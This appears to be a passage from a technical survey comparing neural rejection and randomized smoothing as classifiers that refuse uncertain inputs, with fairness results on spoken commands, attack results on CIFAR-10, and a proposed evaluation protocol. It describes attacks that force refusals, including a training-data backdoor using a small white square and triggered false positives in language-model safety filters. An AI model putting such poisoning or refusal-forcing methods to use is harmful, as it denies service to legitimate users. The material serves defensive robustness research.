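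On CIFAR-10, under six attacks per image with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the system's accuracy on accepted images was 56.2%, compared with 53.0% for the best adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold. The improvement came entirely from rejecting more errors. At least one attack produced an accepted wrong answer on 33.7% of images, compared with 39.1% for the network, but the share of images that the system always accepted and classified correctly was slightly lower, at 43.2% compared with 44.1%. The system has no certified radius, because the theorem for noise on the image doesn't limit how far a small pixel change can move the features.

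## Neural rejection and randomized smoothing compared

Neural rejection (NR) refuses inputs whose features lie far from the training data. Randomized smoothing (RS) refuses inputs when no class clearly leads among the classifier's predictions for their noisy copies. Richards and colleagues compared the two on spoken commands and concluded that RS refuses different groups of speakers at more equal rates than NR does. They measured refusals of clean commands only, so their results don't show which method protects better against attacks.

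### The speech-command study

The study used two sets of recordings. AudioMNIST contains 60 people saying the digits from 0 to 9, most of them men in their twenties with German accents. Each person appears in both the training and the test data, as with a device trained on its users' voices. Common Voice is a public collection of volunteers' recordings, from which Richards and colleagues took 13 short words: "hey", "yes", "no" and the ten digits. People in its test set need not appear in its training set. Of the 49 combinations of gender, accent and age in the test set, 14 never occur in training. Nearly half of the data comes from speakers with US accents.

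Both methods used M5, a small convolutional network that takes the raw sound wave as input. For NR, the researchers trained M5 on unaltered recordings and fitted an SVM to its last-layer features. The system refuses a command if the SVM's highest word probability is below the threshold. For RS, they trained M5 on recordings with added Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) and classified 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 noisy copies of each command. The system refuses a command if the vote among the copies fails the binomial test that PREDICT uses.

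They ran both systems on clean commands and calculated AUC_FPR, the refusal rate averaged over thresholds from 0.001 to 1. Each gap in the table is the largest difference in AUC_FPR between any two groups.

| Measure | NR | RS, 10 copies | RS, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMNIST, all speakers | 0.005 | 0.074 | 0.001 |
| Common Voice, all speakers | 0.337 | 0.116 | 0.001 |
| Common Voice, gender gap | 0.014 | 0.069 | 0.002 |
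| Common Voice, age gap | 0.101 | 0.119 | 0.004 |
| Common Voice, accent gap | 0.273 | 0.178 | 0.003 |

With ten copies, RS did worse than NR on AudioMNIST and had larger gender and age gaps on Common Voice. With 1,000 copies, its gender, age and accent gaps were all smaller than NR's. The accent gap was the largest under both methods.

For RS, groups with more training recordings tended to have fewer refusals. The correlation between a group's number of recordings and its AUC_FPR was −0.65 for accents and −0.43 for ages. For NR, the correlations were −0.04 and −0.32, so a shortage of training data explains little of NR's large accent gap.

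Richards and colleagues conclude that randomized smoothing lets users adjust the number of copies, a control that NR lacks. They recommend rejectors that use sampling because sampling makes wrongful refusals rarer and spreads them more evenly.

### Fewer refusals can mean more accepted attacks

A system that never rejected an input would have scored best in this comparison, with an AUC_FPR of 0 and no gaps. Richards and colleagues leave measuring fairness and attack detection together to future work.

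Another part of the paper tests attacks, but on networks without a rejector. It measures the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget, whose maximum is about 0.3. On Common Voice, M5 scored 0.0003 with ordinary training and 0.0016 with noise of σ = 0.1. Networks like the ones both rejectors are built on therefore fail under almost any attack in the tested range, so any robustness would have to come from the SVM or the vote.

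Using more noisy copies does not help RS distinguish attacks from clean commands. Suppose the classifier assigns the right word to 70% of a clean command's noisy copies and a wrong word to 70% of an attacked command's copies, and in each case assigns one other word to the rest. At α = 0.001, RS refuses both commands with ten copies. With 100 copies it refuses each about one time in five, and with 1,000 it almost always answers both, correctly for the clean command and wrongly for the attacked one.

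RS can still protect a system that rarely abstains, because an attacker has to win the vote first, and a small change to the input can shift the vote only slightly. AUC_FPR doesn't measure that protection either.

Extra copies can also turn refusals into errors for ordinary speakers. If someone's accent causes the network to predict the wrong word on 70% of the noisy copies, the system refuses with ten copies but issues the wrong command with 1,000. The wrong command could be more dangerous than a refusal for the worker at the robotic arm, yet it counts as an improvement under AUC_FPR.

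Evidence suggests that smoothing spreads errors unevenly, at least between classes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that accuracy became more unequal between classes as the noise increased. In a test on networks trained without noise, more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy at σ = 0.5, partly because such networks classify noisy images badly. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) presents what it describes as the first error bound for a smoothed classifier's worst class.

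*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that, even without smoothing, refusing uncertain inputs can widen accuracy gaps between groups, although it usually raises average accuracy. Abstention worked well on models that were equally accurate for every group before any refusals. An audit of a speech system should therefore compare groups' wrong answers as well as their refusals.

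### Different scales and different networks

The two thresholds are also on different scales. Cohen and colleagues ran their tests at α = 0.001, but AUC_FPR gives that setting only a thousandth of the total weight, the same as it gives α = 0.8, where RS makes a prediction even on a vote of 6 to 4.

Much of the difference on Common Voice could come from how NR's probabilities are scaled. NR's AUC_FPR of 0.337 means that its average probability on clean commands was about 0.66. A network of the same kind, trained the same way, classified 87.2% of the words correctly in another part of the speech study. If the SVM was about as accurate, its probabilities were about 21 points too low on average. Rescaling them to match the accuracy would reduce AUC_FPR to about 0.13, close to the 0.116 for RS with ten copies, without changing the order in which NR rejects commands as the threshold rises.

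The networks also differed, because the speech study used noise training only for RS. Its results therefore combine the effect of the rejector with that of the training. Noise training can improve NR as well, as Zhang and colleagues found when they estimated how much an attacker must change a radio signal to alter NR's answer. The average was 0.00167 for a network trained with noise and softened labels, compared with 0.00113 for ordinary training.

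NR has no sample count, but its operator can reduce refusals by lowering the threshold. Having fewer refusals also limits how much the false-positive rate (FPR) can differ between groups. If NR refuses 0.1% of all clean commands, a group that makes up 5% of them can have an FPR of at most 2%. Lowering the threshold lets more attacks through, but adding copies at a fixed α can do the same.

These objections don't affect one result. Within RS, using more copies reduced the accent gap from 0.178 to 0.003 while the networks and the scale stayed the same. With more copies, speakers with the least favoured accents would get far fewer refusals.

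Relative to the average AUC_FPR, however, the accent gap grew with more copies. It was about 1.5 times the average with ten copies and about three times with 10,000 (at least 1.7 times, allowing for rounding). For NR it was 0.8 times. Sampling narrowed the absolute gaps by making refusals rare for everyone, and nobody has shown that RS would have smaller gaps than NR if both refused the same share of clean commands.

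### The nearest comparison under attack

Addepalli and colleagues, who developed the system that adds noise to a network's features, also tested ordinary RS against other rejectors on CIFAR-10. They did not include NR, and the closest substitute is CCAT, which trains a network to give low confidence on altered images. As in their main tests, they allowed each rejector to refuse at most 10% of correctly classified clean images. They ran five attacks on every image with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

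| System | Accepted and right under every attack | Accepted and wrong under some attack | Refused under some attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS | 14.5% | 75.0% | 58.2% |
| Adversarially trained network, confidence threshold | 44.1% | 25.5% | 40.6% |
| CCAT | 0.0% | 1.9% | 100.0% |

The last two columns overlap because one attack may cause a refusal and another an accepted error on the same image.

RS did badly here partly because the attacks were large. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, which is beyond any radius that RS could certify with a noise level of σ = 0.25. The result is consistent with RS's guarantee, but it shows that a smoothing vote can accept many attacks outside the certified radius, even with a threshold that rejects a fair number of clean images.

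CCAT's 1.9% understates how often it accepts errors, because an attack designed for it produced accepted errors on 28.6% of images at the same threshold. For every image, at least one of the five attacks also made CCAT refuse to answer, so it never answered correctly under all five. An operator who cares only about accepted errors might choose CCAT over RS, but one who needs the system to keep answering would not.

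### Guarantees, controls and cost

The main differences between NR and RS are these:

| | NR | RS |
|---|---|---|
| Proof against attacks | None | CERTIFY gives a radius within which the answer can't change |
| Controls | Threshold | Noise level, error level α, number of copies, radius cut-off |
| Computing cost | One network run, plus comparisons with stored examples | One network run for each noisy copy |
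| Unfamiliar inputs | Score falls with distance from the training data | Accepts them if the noisy copies agree |
| Same input submitted twice | Same decision | Decision can differ |
| Forced refusals | No proven limit | Proven limit for inputs with a large enough radius |

The speech study used PREDICT, which does not provide a certified radius, the strongest guarantee RS offers. At α = 0.5, even PREDICT's guarantee is very loose.

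RS has more controls than NR, including a radius cut-off that NR can't offer, but NR's single threshold gives finer control over the refusal rate. If ten copies split between two words, the p-value can take only six values: 0.002, 0.021, 0.109, 0.344, 0.754 and 1. Moving α from 0.03 to 0.10 therefore has no effect. Adding copies gives RS more possible settings but requires more computation. NR's score can take any value in a range, so an operator can set almost any FPR, limited mainly by the number of calibration recordings.

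RS takes much more computation than NR. In Sotgiu's tests on CIFAR-10, NR took about half a millisecond per image, while Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one image. They used a larger network and different hardware, but most of the difference comes from running that network 100,000 times. In the speech study, RS needed 1,000 runs per command to beat NR on all three group gaps.

NR rejects inputs that differ from its training data, which is its main strength but probably also causes some of its unfairness. The SVM can reject an unfamiliar voice just as it rejects an attack. NR's AUC_FPR rose from 0.005 on AudioMNIST, where the training data included every speaker, to 0.337 on Common Voice. The second task was also harder, since M5's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 87.2%, so unfamiliar voices may account for only part of the increase. RS, in contrast, can accept unfamiliar inputs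 that it should reject. If a cat-and-dog classifier labels 95% of the noisy copies of a frog "dog", RS returns "dog" and can even certify that prediction.

### Attacks that force a refusal

An attacker may want the system to reject inputs, either to stop a factory's robotic arm from obeying any command or to flood a review team with so many rejected files that it misses a real threat. Security researchers call this an attack on availability, because it makes the system unusable without causing a wrong answer.

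Refusals are often easier to cause than errors. In the one-feature example used earlier for NR, the cup has a feature value of 3. The system stops accepting "cup" at about 4.15 and starts accepting "detergent" at about 4.85. An attacker must raise this value by about 1.85 to cause an error, but only by about 1.15 to cause a refusal. Widening the gap between the two regions makes errors harder to cause, but it can make refusals easier.

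Some rejectors refuse altered inputs even when nobody is trying to fool them. Addepalli and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every colour value in CIFAR-10 images by one level out of 255. CCAT refused 78.6% of these images at its strict 1% threshold, although an ordinary network classified 92.4% of them correctly. A little dirt on a camera lens could cause similar refusals.

The harm depends on what handles the refused inputs. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, describe the average cost per input as

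c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback,

where a is the share of inputs the system refuses and c_fallback is the cost of handling each one. If a human review costs 1,000 times as much as a network run, raising the refusal rate from 5% to 50% increases the average cost from 51 to 501 network runs. A cheaper, less accurate fallback avoids this bill, but then more users get worse answers.

Lorenz and colleagues also showed that an attacker can prepare such an attack during training. For every 100 ordinary images in a training set of handwritten digits, they added one image with a small white square in one corner and a random label. The network never learned a stable answer for images with the square. It could still certify 97.2% of ordinary test images against changes of up to 0.02 per pixel, so a routine evaluation would not reveal the problem. With the square added, it could certify only 33.8%,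 so anyone who knew about the square could use it to trigger refusals.

At a larger budget of 0.05, however, the network certified 93.6% of the images with the square. Accuracy on such images averaged only 8.8% across the networks trained for different budgets, so most of those certified answers must have been wrong. Lorenz and colleagues tested certifiers that calculate bounds layer by layer, not RS, but any system with a fallback that uses a lot of resources is vulnerable to forced refusals in the same way.

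Randomized smoothing with a radius cut-off has a proven limit on refusals caused by small changes to the input, but the limit applies only to inputs whose radius is well above the cut-off. Neural rejection has no comparable proof for any input.

Attackers can also damage a confidence score without changing any answers. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made tiny changes to ImageNet photographs that left accuracy unchanged but made networks more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. A confidence threshold would then reject right answers before wrong ones. The attack worked on softmax confidence and SelectiveNet, among others. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a hospital whose system becomes overloaded with unnecessary analyses. *LLM Safeguard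 is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed a similar problem in language models by triggering false positives in their safety filters to block legitimate requests.

The attacker could even be the system's owner. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that an operator can deliberately lower a model's confidence for a chosen group to deny its members service, while overall performance remains strong. This would look like ordinary caution to the people affected. The paper proposes an audit to check whether the reported confidence is genuine. This also matters for the speech study's measure, because one can't tell from a large accent gap whether poor training data or someone's decision caused it.

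### A fair test

A fair comparison of NR and RS would proceed as follows:

1. Build both rejectors on the same network, trained with the same noise, and include a plain confidence threshold on that network as a baseline.
2. Set each threshold on separate clean recordings to give the same FPR, such as 1% or 5%.
3. Attack both systems with the same perturbation budget, using attacks that take each rejector into account.
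4. Report robust risk with rejection, and also how often an attacker can force a refusal.
5. Report refusals and accepted errors for each group of speakers.
6. Report the computing cost per command.

The second step is to recalibrate α for each number of copies so that the FPR stays the same, which would show what extra copies contribute. If 1,000 copies still catch more attacks than ten, or produce smaller group gaps, the improvement comes from a more accurate vote rather than a more lenient rule. Common Voice has 7,634 validation recordings, enough to set a 1% FPR with a standard deviation of about 0.11 percentage points. Sotgiu and colleagues plot NR's accuracy under attack against its FPR for several budgets, and the same plot for RS would allow a direct comparison.

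Attacking both systems equally hard takes care. Zhang and colleagues compared NR with a detector that tries to reconstruct each radio signal and rejects those it reconstructs badly. Earlier tests of that detector had attacked only the classifier, so they wrote a new attack that first causes a wrong answer and then reduces the reconstruction error until the detector accepts the signal. They also set both systems to reject 10% of clean signals.

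For NR, the attack should avoid the flat region where every score is low, where earlier attacks on DNR got stuck. For RS, it should average over many noisy copies at each step and continue until the wrong word wins by enough to pass the binomial test. RS makes a new random decision each time, so testers need to state how many tries the attacker gets. In the earlier example with 70% of the votes and 100 copies, an attacked command gets through about 78% of the time on one try and about 95% of the time within two tries.

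Robust risk does not count forced refusals, so they need their own measure. Addepalli and colleagues report the share of images that at least one attack can make the classifier refuse. The total robust loss from *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* is a finer measure.

Reporting results by group requires more recordings than reporting only an overall result. If a group has 50 test recordings and a true FPR of 5%, its measured rate has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The largest gap among 14 accents could look large by chance alone. Testers should give a margin of error for each group and fix the threshold before looking at the gaps.

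Which versions of the two methods are worth comparing depends on the available compute. A small device that can run the network at most 100 times per command can't use the 10,000 copies that gave RS its best figures. For that device, the relevant comparison is between RS with 100 copies and NR on a network that needs up to 100 times as much compute per run.
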